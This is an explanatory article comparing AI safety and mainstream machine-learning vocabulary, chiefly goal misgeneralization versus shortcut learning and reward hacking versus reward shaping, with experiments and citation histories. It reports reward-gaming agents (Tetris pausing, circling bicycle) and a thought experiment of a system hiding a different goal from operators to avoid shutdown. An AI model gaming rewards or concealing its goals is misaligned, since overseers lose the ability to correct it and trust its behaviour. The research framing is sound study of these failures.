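# Parallel vocabularies and rediscovered concepts in AI safety and mainstream machine learning

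## Two research communities and the ways one idea gets two names

AI safety and mainstream machine learning are overlapping research communities that study how learned systems behave and why they fail. They started from different worries and have often worked on the same or closely related ideas under different names. Where a safety researcher writes about "goal misgeneralization", a computer-vision researcher may write about "shortcut learning". The safety problem of "eliciting latent knowledge" is close to older language research on "probing classifiers". Conversely, "alignment" and "robustness" each have several meanings, depending on who is writing.

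The common complaint that AI safety researchers have rediscovered ideas already known in machine learning may be right for some pairs of terms and wrong for others. Several of the safety papers in question cite the earlier work, so those are not cases of rediscovery.

### The two communities

Mainstream machine learning consists of researchers who learned the field through the established conferences and journals of machine learning, language processing and computer vision, and who publish there. The main general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the main language conferences are ACL and EMNLP. Their work usually starts from a task, a dataset and a score. Researchers ask how to improve the score, or why a model with a good score fails on particular inputs.

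Researchers in the AI safety community came to the subject out of concern about harm from advanced AI. They start by imagining a system so capable that people could no longer correct its mistakes, then work backwards to problems that can be studied now. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this line of thought to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both warned that a superhuman machine could be a catastrophe for humanity. According to Roytburg and Miller, the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into a technical agenda. It listed five problems: harmful side effects, "reward hacking" (getting a high score by means the designers did not intend), supervision of work that takes a lot of effort to check, safe exploration, and robustness to "distributional shift" (coping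 with data unlike the training data). Machine-learning researchers had already been working on distributional shift for years.

The safety community also has its own places to publish. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) names two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, as central platforms, and notes that safety work often comes out as a preprint before any peer review. Independent institutes and teams inside AI companies do much of the research.

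Many people belong to both communities. John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also developed some of the most widely used algorithms in mainstream reinforcement learning. Safety papers also appear in large numbers at mainstream conferences. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues, nine of them mainstream and three devoted to ethics, fairness or security. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 2,874 papers that dealt with safety and not with AI ethics, a little under 3% of the total. Of the 9,634 people whose papers in the collection were all of this kind, 8,401 had only one. Some of them must be students starting their careers, but the figure is also consistent with mainstream researchers writing on a safety topic once and then returning to other work.

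(The number that Roytburg and Miller stress most, that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one camp, concerns the divide between safety and AI *ethics*, the study of present harms such as biased decisions. It does not measure the distance between safety and mainstream machine learning.)

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found the two communities just as hard to separate by subject. They searched two databases of indexed research for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, added papers by following citations from eleven influential works, and kept 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, a standard topic in statistics. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", which included corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Corrigibility is one of the safety community's most characteristic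 topics. The search ended in November 2023 and left out the forums and most preprints, so the review surely undercounts that community. Still, much of the research described as safety work comes from people outside it.

### Training, distribution shift, reward and proxies

Both communities rely on a handful of basic concepts.

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the model's average error small on a set of examples. For example, an engineer can train a network on 100,000 photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "dog", adjusting the parameters a little after each batch, and the network's guesses come to match the labels.

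Training examples come from some probability distribution P, and training looks for parameters θ that minimize the expected loss (a measure of how wrong the model is) over P. A good score on fresh examples from P is evidence that the model will do well on further examples from P, but much weaker evidence about examples from a different distribution Q. Distribution shift occurs when a model trained on P is given examples from Q, as when the cat-and-dog network receives pencil drawings. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the common label "out of distribution" for a model in a setting it was not trained for. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) objected to comparisons between image classifiers and dermatologists because the classifier reaches its low error only on test images drawn from the same distribution as the training images.

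Reinforcement learning replaces the labelled examples with trial and error. An agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training makes actions that led to more total reward more likely. A chess program might get 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers.

For chess, the rule captures what the designers want. Elsewhere, designers usually settle for a proxy, a measurable quantity that they optimize in place of what they care about. A video site that wants satisfied viewers, for example, may train its recommender on minutes watched. CSET points out that specifying an objective works well where the metric closely tracks what people want but can cause trouble in more complex situations.

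A bad proxy can do damage without distribution shift. For example, a recommender can find videos that people watch to the end and regret, even when its viewers stay the same. A model can also fail under distribution shift when the reward function was correct in every training episode.

### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists distinguish two errors that names can cause. Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name, in 1904, according to *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter et al., 2024). In 1927 Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two things differ because their names do. His example was "intelligence" and "achievement". If tests of the two measure nearly the same thing, a correlation between the scores shows very little about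 whether intelligent children do well at school.

Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give examples from personality questionnaires. Two scales labelled "orderliness" are a jingle because one uses the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other uses "I can never find anything". The statement "I finish whatever I begin" is used to measure both "grit" and "conscientiousness", which is a jangle. Both errors have many chances to occur, since one database of psychological tests holds more than 38,000 constructs (the traits and states that tests are supposed to measure).

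Two names for one thing do no harm by themselves. The fallacy is to assume that different names refer to different things, and a paper that coins a term can avoid encouraging this mistake by stating which older term the new one matches. When nobody connects the two terms, people repeat work. Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) quotes the psychologist Jack Block, who complained in 1995 that the jingle and jangle fallacies "waste scientific time" and attributed some of the redundancy to "the absence of historical knowledge".

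Looking only for jangles would be a mistake, though, because a field that worries only about redundancy will merge ideas that differ. Hartman (2026) argues in *Beyond redundancy* that research on organizations has made this mistake, partly because redundancy is easier to test for, by giving the same people both questionnaires and seeing whether the answers correlate. Hartman's own material contains a borderline case, where neither "the same" nor "different" is a good description. Employees may feel attached to an employer out of affection or out of obligation, and a meta-analysis found a correlation of about 0.63 between the two. That is high, but squaring it shows that each measure accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other.

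Machine learning has no standard way to check whether two terms name the same idea, as psychologists can by giving the same people two questionnaires. Researchers can compare the two communities' definitions, and sometimes they can run both communities' tests on the same model.

Mainstream machine learning also has many jingles and jangles. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* lists technical terms whose everyday meaning implies claims that nobody argued for, such as "curiosity" and "fear" as names for techniques and "reading comprehension" as the name of a task. It also describes how fairness researchers borrowed "disparate impact" from law and used it for simple equations about statistical parity between groups. Under the legal doctrine, an employer can defend a practice by showing a business need for it, but the equations have no term for that need.

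One example of jangle is the trouble that models have with unfamiliar data, which comes up under "domain adaptation", "domain generalization", "out-of-distribution detection" and "robustness to corruptions". These tasks are partly different, but they overlap enough that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had to split them between two of their eight types of risk, "non-stationary distributions" and "noise and outliers". A model's reliance on cues that happened to predict the right answer in training also has several names. CSET notes that some people call interpretability "explainability", and Roytburg and Miller pair it with the ethics community's "transparency", since both respond to the difficulty of seeing why a model does what it does. Vocabulary differs between AI safety and mainstream machine learning, but it also differs between other groups, some of them within the mainstream.

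### Two questions about any pair of names

Most pairs of names fall into one of four categories, based on how close the two ideas are. The categories differ in how much of the work done under one name can be used under the other.

- The names stand for the same formal object. Someone can translate one definition into the other line by line, and every theorem comes along.
- One idea is a special case of the other. Whatever holds for all rectangles holds for squares, but a result about squares needs checking before anyone applies it to rectangles.
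- Both sides describe the same phenomenon under different assumptions. Psychologists study stress by asking people how they feel and by measuring the hormone cortisol. Wulff and Mata use this pair to warn that similar wording does not make two constructs identical. Results carry over only as far as the assumptions do.
- The connection is an analogy. "Fear" in reinforcement learning may owe its name to animals, but an experiment on frightened rats is no evidence about the algorithm. An analogy can suggest what to try next, and that can be worth a lot, but it lends no support to the result.

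The later author may have known the earlier work and cited it, known it and given the idea a new name, or not known it. Only the last of these is rediscovery. A paper can also cite an old idea and rename it, and a reader can then still follow the citation back to the earlier work.

Whether one idea came from another is often harder to establish than how similar the two are. A citation proves that the author knew of the earlier work, though not how well. A missing citation is weak evidence that the author didn't know of it, because people leave out work they know, forget where they met an idea, or judge the older work too distant to mention. Authors' later accounts of where an idea came from are usually better evidence, though the authors have a stake in the answer.

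Neither answer determines the other. Two researchers can reach the same formula independently, and an author can cite a predecessor whose idea is only loosely similar.

### Tai's model

Both questions have unusually clear answers in a case from medicine. Doctors can test for diabetes by giving a patient a sugary drink and measuring blood glucose several times over the next few hours. The area under the resulting curve summarizes how much glucose the patient's blood carried over the whole period. Tai (1994) proposed a way to compute this area in *A mathematical model for the determination of total area*, published in the journal *Diabetes Care*. The method divides the area into strips between consecutive readings, treats each strip as a rectangle with a triangle on top, and adds up the pieces.

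If the readings are 5, 9 and 7 units at 0, 60 and 120 minutes, the first strip is a rectangle of 60 × 5 = 300 plus a triangle of ½ × 60 × 4 = 120, or 420 in total. The second is 60 × 7 = 420 plus ½ × 60 × 2 = 60, or 480, so the whole area is 900. Multiplying each strip's width by the average of its two readings gives the same areas, 60 × 7 = 420 and 60 × 8 = 480. The two methods always agree because a rectangle with a right-angled triangle on top is a trapezoid. "Tai's model" is therefore the same formula as the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in a first calculus course and Babylonian astronomers used before 50 BCE to track Jupiter.

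Readers of the journal noticed. Price (2010), writing on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes a letter that called the model "nothing but a simple geometrical formula". In her published reply, Tai wrote that she had worked the method out independently in 1981, during a session with her statistical adviser, and that colleagues at her obesity research centre already used it as "Tai's formula" and wanted something to cite. If her account is accurate, this is rediscovery in the strict sense, because she did not know the method already existed and neither the reviewers nor the editors told her. The paper had more than 500 citations by March 2025.

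The formula was correct, but the rediscovery left out what mathematicians already knew about it. Tai checked her method against a count of graph-paper squares under the curve, which she treated as the true value. The trapezoidal rule already had a known error bound. For a smooth curve over an interval of length L, cut into n equal strips, the error is at most M·L³/(12n²), where M is the largest absolute value of the curve's second derivative, a measure of how sharply it bends. Doubling the number of strips therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. A diabetes researcher deciding how many blood samples to take could use that fact, and would have found it in a textbook under the older name.

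## Goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning

AI safety researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization" when an agent receives correct feedback in training but competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. Computer-vision researchers speak of "shortcut learning" when a model relies on a cue that gives right answers on familiar data and wrong ones elsewhere. In both cases, the system did well in training for a reason its designers did not intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave a general account of shortcuts two years before the two papers that defined goal misgeneralization. This would be a clear case of rediscovery if the safety researchers had overlooked that account and the work behind it.

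### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcuts with a toy task in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. It did no better than random guessing on pictures that broke the arrangement, because it had learned to classify the pictures by the shape's location.

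The rules that a network could follow in this task form four nested sets:

- All possible rules, including useless ones. "Answer 'star' if there is a white pixel" fails at once, since both shapes contain white pixels.
- Rules that fit the training pictures. Some of them are overfitted, meaning that they give wrong answers on new pictures from the same distribution.
- Rules that also work on new pictures from the same distribution. There are at least three here: go by shape, go by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by location.
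- The intended rule, which keeps working when the distribution changes. Here that is shape.

A shortcut is a rule that works on new data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different one, so tests on the training distribution can't expose it. Shape and location fit the training pictures equally well, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Which rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the combined effect of its architecture, training data, loss and training procedure. A convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut because it applies the same operations to every part of an image.

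D'Amour and colleagues described the same problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, also from 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models may behave very differently on data from other distributions.

Geirhos and colleagues also briefly describe two kinds of failure in agents as shortcuts. One is exploiting a loophole in the reward function. A program meant to play Tetris, for example, learned to pause the game to avoid losing. The other occurs when a robot trained in a simulator adapts to details of the simulation and then does badly in the real world. Varying the colours, textures and lighting in the simulator helps a lot.

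Safety researchers distinguish the Tetris program's failure, which required a flawed reward function, from the robot's, which can happen with a correct one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. An agent that exploits a flawed reward function scores highly on it, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward function it was trained with. Geirhos and colleagues' term "shortcut" therefore covers more than goal misgeneralization.

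### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

An agent in unfamiliar conditions may stop acting competently, which Langosco and colleagues call a failure of capability generalization. It may instead competently pursue a goal its designers did not want, which they call goal misgeneralization. To distinguish the two, they used a criterion for whether behaviour is goal-directed from earlier work by Orseau and colleagues on "agents and devices".

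The criterion compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of the situations an agent met and the actions it took. On the "agent" explanation, the behaviour aims at some reward function R. Each R has a prior weight η(R), and p(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing R would produce τ. Summing over all candidate reward functions gives the agent mixture:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

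On the "device" explanation, the behaviour follows some fixed rule d for turning situations into actions, without any aim. Summing over all such rules gives the device mixture:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

A policy, which is an agent's rule for choosing actions, undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. These are the probabilities of a path τ under the agent mixture, which covers simple goals, and the device mixture, which covers rules for choosing actions. There are vastly more rules than simple goals, so the device mixture gives each rule little weight, and a path that heads straight for some square is much more probable under the agent mixture.

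The criterion worked in a small grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked to where the goal had been during training was an agent, compared with 0.0674 for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. Langosco and colleagues admit that the sums become intractable in large environments, and for their video-game agents they simply proposed a goal that fitted the behaviour.

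*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization without relying on reinforcement learning. It calls a model capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make the model do the task well there. It calls the model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the model does well at that goal without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is still capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with that task.

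This definition is broader because it applies to classifiers and language models. It is also stricter in one respect, because it excludes models that can no longer do the intended task. Neither definition requires a mesa-optimizer or any internal representation of a goal.

Shah and colleagues explain the cause of goal misgeneralization in terms that D'Amour and colleagues could have used. Two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on the training data but differ on the test data, and inductive bias and chance determine which one training finds. The star-and-moon network is an example.

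### Coins, gems, keys and a bad guide

Langosco and colleagues ran most of their experiments on modified games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically so that agents can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

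Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and more randomization improved it further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels, the trained agents could find coins anywhere in a level.

The agent's behaviour didn't show what it had learned to pursue, because it fit both "move right" and "go to the end wall". Langosco and colleagues therefore built an end wall that the agent could pass through, and all 114 times it reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. But the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so the policy and critic had learned different proxies within the same system.

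In one maze game, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things. Nothing in the training levels distinguished the two goals, just as nothing in the star-and-moon network's training pictures indicated that shape mattered.

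The keys-and-chests environment is different because the proxy was imperfect even in training. The agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory.

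Shah and colleagues found a striking example in an existing agent that its developers had not designed to show the problem. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, and it received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that used a wrong order, the agent still followed it and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe each one.

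Shah and colleagues also found a case of goal misgeneralization without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked arithmetic examples. Each had exactly two unknowns, and in each the model asked for the missing values before answering. When given a problem with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was. They describe the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before answering. A language researcher could as easily call this a shortcut, since a question always came before the answer in the examples.

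### What competence adds

The safety papers focus mainly on how bad the failure can get. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, and an agent that does nothing scores about zero. The agent that followed the anti-expert did far worse than one acting at random, because it could still navigate well and went to the wrong spheres.

The concept of goal misgeneralization adds to shortcut learning a distinction between incompetent behavior and competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Geirhos and colleagues classify rules by whether they work on new data, so a rule that produces nonsense and a rule that produces skilled pursuit of something harmful both count as failures. Langosco and colleagues argue that the difference matters more as systems become more capable, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily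 bad states, while an incapable one can only cause accidents.

Shah and colleagues extend the argument with a thought experiment about two systems. One does its task as intended, while the other has a different goal and knows that its operators will shut it down if it misbehaves. Both behave identically in training, so training scores cannot be used to tell them apart. The star-and-moon example has the same structure, but here the second system would also have a reason to conceal the difference.

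The evidence for the danger is still limited. The anti-expert experiment shows that competent failure can be worse than random behaviour in one environment. It doesn't show how often training produces wrong goals, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples provide little evidence about this because they were built to demonstrate goal misgeneralization.

It is also debatable how widely the distinction applies. Langosco and colleagues think that capability and goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model only gives answers. Shah and colleagues nevertheless apply their definition to image classifiers. They say that a classifier that recognized wolves by the snow in the background had the misgeneralized goal "detect snow" and kept the capability "image feature detection". Almost any working classifier would have that capability, so calling snow a goal adds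 little to calling it a shortcut. The safety term is more useful for describing an agent that takes many steps and can recover from obstacles.

### Who cited whom

The papers' citations contradict the charge of rediscovery. Langosco and colleagues cite Geirhos and colleagues twice, once on why models prefer simpler features and once in a review of out-of-distribution failures. They also cite D'Amour and colleagues and state that CoinRun and the mazes are underspecified in the sense that paper describes. They credit Singh and colleagues (2010) with earlier observations about proxy rewards.

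Shah and colleagues do not cite Geirhos and colleagues, but they do cite D'Amour and colleagues and call goal misgeneralization a subproblem of robustness, "whether described as distributional shift", underspecification or spurious correlations. They also discuss several of the experiments on which the shortcut literature relies. Both papers use a 2018 study of a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from. Geirhos and colleagues present the hospital as a shortcut feature, while Shah and colleagues present "detect hospital" as a misgeneralized goal.

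The idea seems to have reached the safety papers by a separate route. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of related worries to 2016 posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about mesa-optimizers. The cheese maze and the keys-and-chests game both came from posts on the AI Alignment Forum. Vision researchers had been writing about dataset bias since at least 2011, and the people who wrote the early posts may or may not have known that work. The connection between the two lines of work had appeared in print by 2022.

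For a while, the safety community also called goal misgeneralization "objective robustness failure". Langosco and colleagues used that name in an earlier version of their paper, then switched to the term Rohin Shah had proposed so that the phenomenon would not have two names.

Mainstream papers also cite the safety literature, though not very often. Geirhos and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for reward hacking. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the whole subject, cites Langosco and colleagues as one of four examples of shortcuts in reinforcement learning. The citation appears in a list of directions for future research, and the survey does not cite Shah and colleagues.

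*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes what looks like a textbook case of goal misgeneralization but never mentions the term in its main text. In a simulator, three models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements were told to put a spoon on a towel, and all three picked up a can of coke. The spoon task came from one part of their training data and the coke task from another. This fits Shah and colleagues' definition well if the models could do the spoon task after a little tuning, which is likely since they had trained on it. Xing and colleagues may have known the safety term and had no use for it, but a reader who searches for "goal misgeneralization" will have trouble finding one of its better examples in robotics.

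### Four names within the mainstream

Mainstream machine learning researchers also used different names for related problems. Geirhos and colleagues listed "covariate shift", "anti-causal learning", "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect" among the names for related work, and hoped to bring the communities together. Four years later, Steinmann and colleagues still found separate literatures on shortcuts, spurious correlations, Clever Hans behaviour and confounders. Each of the seven earlier surveys they list covers work under only one of these terms. Because methods are developed under different names, researchers rarely compare them.

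Steinmann and colleagues propose calling a correlation spurious if it links the right answer to a feature that isn't relevant to the task. They define a shortcut as a model's reliance on such a correlation, and treat Clever Hans behaviour as the same thing as using a shortcut. The name comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading people's faces.

"Confounder" is a jingle, a single term used for different concepts. In causal analysis it means a common cause of two things. For example, a duck's webbed feet help explain both why it lives on water and why people class it as a waterbird, so the two are correlated. Many machine-learning papers instead use "confounder" for the misleading feature itself, such as the water in the background of a photo. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the causal meaning and calling the misleading feature a "shortcut".

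Under all these names, the mainstream work gave safety researchers things that their own literature lacked.

The first is a family of training methods for data with known subgroups. Suppose that 95% of the waterbirds in a dataset appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A model that looks only at the background is right 95% of the time, yet it is wrong about every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss and may settle for this. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the average loss of whichever group does worst:

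min over θ of max over g of E[loss(θ) | group g]

The method needs some examples that break the correlation. If every waterbird in the dataset were on water, the shortcut would work for every group, and the method could not correct it. The original CoinRun training levels had no such examples. The 2% of levels with a randomly placed coin correspond to the waterbirds on land.

Shortcut learning researchers also had the advantage of benchmarks. Steinmann and colleagues list 29 datasets with documented spurious correlations, and grade them by whether the spurious cue appears in every example of one class, in some examples of one class only, or in several classes at different rates. Most are image classification datasets, and none involves training an agent by reward, so the safety researchers' modified games added a kind of test that these datasets lacked.

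Causal analysis can explain why a correlation breaks. If A causes B, a model can predict A from B quite well until somebody changes B directly. Langosco and colleagues suggest that methods for learning predictors that hold across several environments might help an agent find the true cause of its reward. These methods tend to need strong assumptions, such as a known causal graph or data from experiments that intervene on the features.

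Xing and colleagues add a formula for when a mixed dataset invites a shortcut. Take two equally large sub-datasets that share neither viewpoints nor tasks, and suppose that viewpoint and task vary independently within each. Let C be the sum of the four entropies (measures of variety, in bits) of viewpoint and task in the two parts. The normalized mutual information between viewpoint and task, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other, is then

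4 / (C + 4)

With one viewpoint and one task in each part, C is 0 and the result is 1, so knowing the viewpoint is enough to identify the task. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each part, C is 8 and the result falls to 1/3.

Variety in training data helps if it breaks the link between the cue and the goal. A real robot arm trained on two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint, succeeded in 20% of trials that swapped the viewpoints. Adding a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised this to 75%. But in a simulated experiment, success fell to zero when the number of viewpoints rose from 2 to 10, because each task then had its own viewpoint, which identified the task exactly. Langosco and colleagues had made the same point about CoinRun, where thousands of varied levels did not help as long as the coin stayed at the end.

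### Training against the worst case

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies a training method from mainstream reinforcement learning to goal misgeneralization. It cites Geirhos and colleagues and describes goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, with the emphasis on shortcut reward functions. The team included David Krueger, who had worked on the CoinRun paper, and Michael Dennis, who had helped develop the training method. Dennis and others had promoted the method as a way to train agents more efficiently and make them more capable in unfamiliar environments.

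A policy's regret on a level is the best return any policy could get there minus the return this policy gets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" if a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall well short on the true goal. A level with the coin in the middle is distinguishing, unlike one with the coin at the end.

Ordinary training maximizes average return, but in practice it stops at some policy within a small margin ε of the best. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that perfectly pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most α below the best. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at this policy. The theorem shows that ordinary training can produce goal misgeneralization under these conditions,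 but not how likely it is to do so.

The alternative is to minimize the maximum regret. An adversary finds the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains on those. If the policy ignores the coin, the adversary will move it. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle have no regret anywhere, so any policy within ε of the optimum has a regret of at most ε on every level. Its return therefore stays within ε of the best possible, however the mix of levels changes after training.

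Maximizing the worst-case return would not give the same protection as minimizing regret. If some level is unsolvable, every policy scores zero on it, so good and bad policies have the same worst-case return. Every policy has zero regret on an unsolvable level, because no policy could have done better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested ordinary and regret-based training in three grid worlds. In one the cheese was usually in a corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents in the corner and keys-and-chests worlds pursued the proxy until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish world, 1% was enough, so the 2% figure from CoinRun is evidently not a general threshold. All the regret-based methods solved the corner world at 1%.

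The strongest version used an adversary that could edit levels, and it calculated regret from the exact best return on each level. It was robust in all three worlds at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. Outside such small worlds, the best return is usually impossible to compute. When the same adversary estimated it from the highest score so far, the method did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests, where agents rarely reached a high score on distinguishing levels by luck.

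The method also needs access to distinguishing levels, or a way to make them. It could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the original training levels contained none, if edits could create them. The reward function must also be correct in those rare situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that research on spurious correlations in supervised learning relies on the same assumption.

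## Specification gaming and reward misspecification

Preventing goal misgeneralization does little good if the reward function is wrong, because an agent can then get a high score by doing something its designers never wanted. Safety researchers call this behavior "specification gaming" or "reward hacking", and call the underlying fault "reward misspecification". Reinforcement learning researchers ran into the problem in the 1990s and by 1999 had proved a theorem about one common form of it. Economists and management scholars had been writing about the human version since the 1970s.

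### The bicycle that went in circles

An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long task may never reach the end by trial and error. Designers therefore often add small rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed building up complex behaviour in animals from simple steps.

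Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) used shaping to teach a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and collected the reward whenever it was heading towards the goal.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) shows the flaw on a short chain of states, but two states are enough. Suppose an agent can move from A to B, and from B either back to A or on to the goal, which gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. Every move between A and B gives a reward of −1. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for moving from A to B. The last column of the table shows a different scheme, in which each state has a "potential" Φ (Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 3) and the agent receives the change in potential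 on every move.

| Move | Original reward | With a bonus for progress | With a potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| B to A | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One full lap | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the simple bonus, each extra lap adds 1 to the total, so the agent scores higher the longer it delays reaching the goal. With the potential, the agent loses on the return trip whatever it gained on the way out, so a lap lowers the total by 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

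Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ must have the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, the move from A to B earns 2.7. The move back costs 3, but it comes one step later and so counts as 2.7, and the two cancel. Over an endless path with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, all the intermediate terms cancel in the same way:

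Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

The total shaping reward depends only on the starting state s₀, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not affect which policy is best.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Any other kind of added reward can make the optimal policy worse at the original task, unless the designer knows more about the environment. This result explained several known "bugs", including one in which a soccer program rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

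The theorem also helps designers choose a potential. The ideal one is the best return obtainable from each state, but even a rough estimate, such as minus the distance to the goal, can speed up learning. However, the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the optimal policies under the original reward function. If that function fails to capture what the designer wants, potential-based shaping won't correct it.

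According to *Reward Shaping*, in 1975 Evan Porteus published a result similar to part of Ng and colleagues' reward-shaping theorem, under the name "transformation method". Ng and colleagues re-established that result and added the converse. It is unclear whether they knew of Porteus's paper, so this may not be a rediscovery, and neither work involves AI safety.

### Rewards that differ from the goal on purpose

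A reward function that differs from the designer's goal isn't always a mistake. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) formally separates the two. A fitness function scores the agent's whole life from the outside, while the reward function is what the agent learns from. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness, even if it doesn't resemble the fitness function.

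In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each time step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions and found that many did better than any reward based on hunger alone. The best included a small penalty for thirst, about 0.04. Some others made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agent drank plenty and ate too little. A safety researcher would call that reward hacking, but the paper describes it only as a low-fitness part of the search space.

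Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked whether an agent's goals should be the same as its designer's, a question they thought people seldom asked. Their agent searched three corridors for worms and could see a worm only when standing on it. With a reward of 1 per worm, which was exactly what the designers wanted, the agent ate 0.0000086 worms per step. An agent moving at random ate 0.006. When rewarded mostly for trying actions it had not taken recently, their agent ate 0.0745.

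A perfectly specified reward can produce terrible behaviour in an agent with limited memory or planning. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent without such limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. If they are right, the case for deliberately using such a reward weakens as agents' memory and planning improve.

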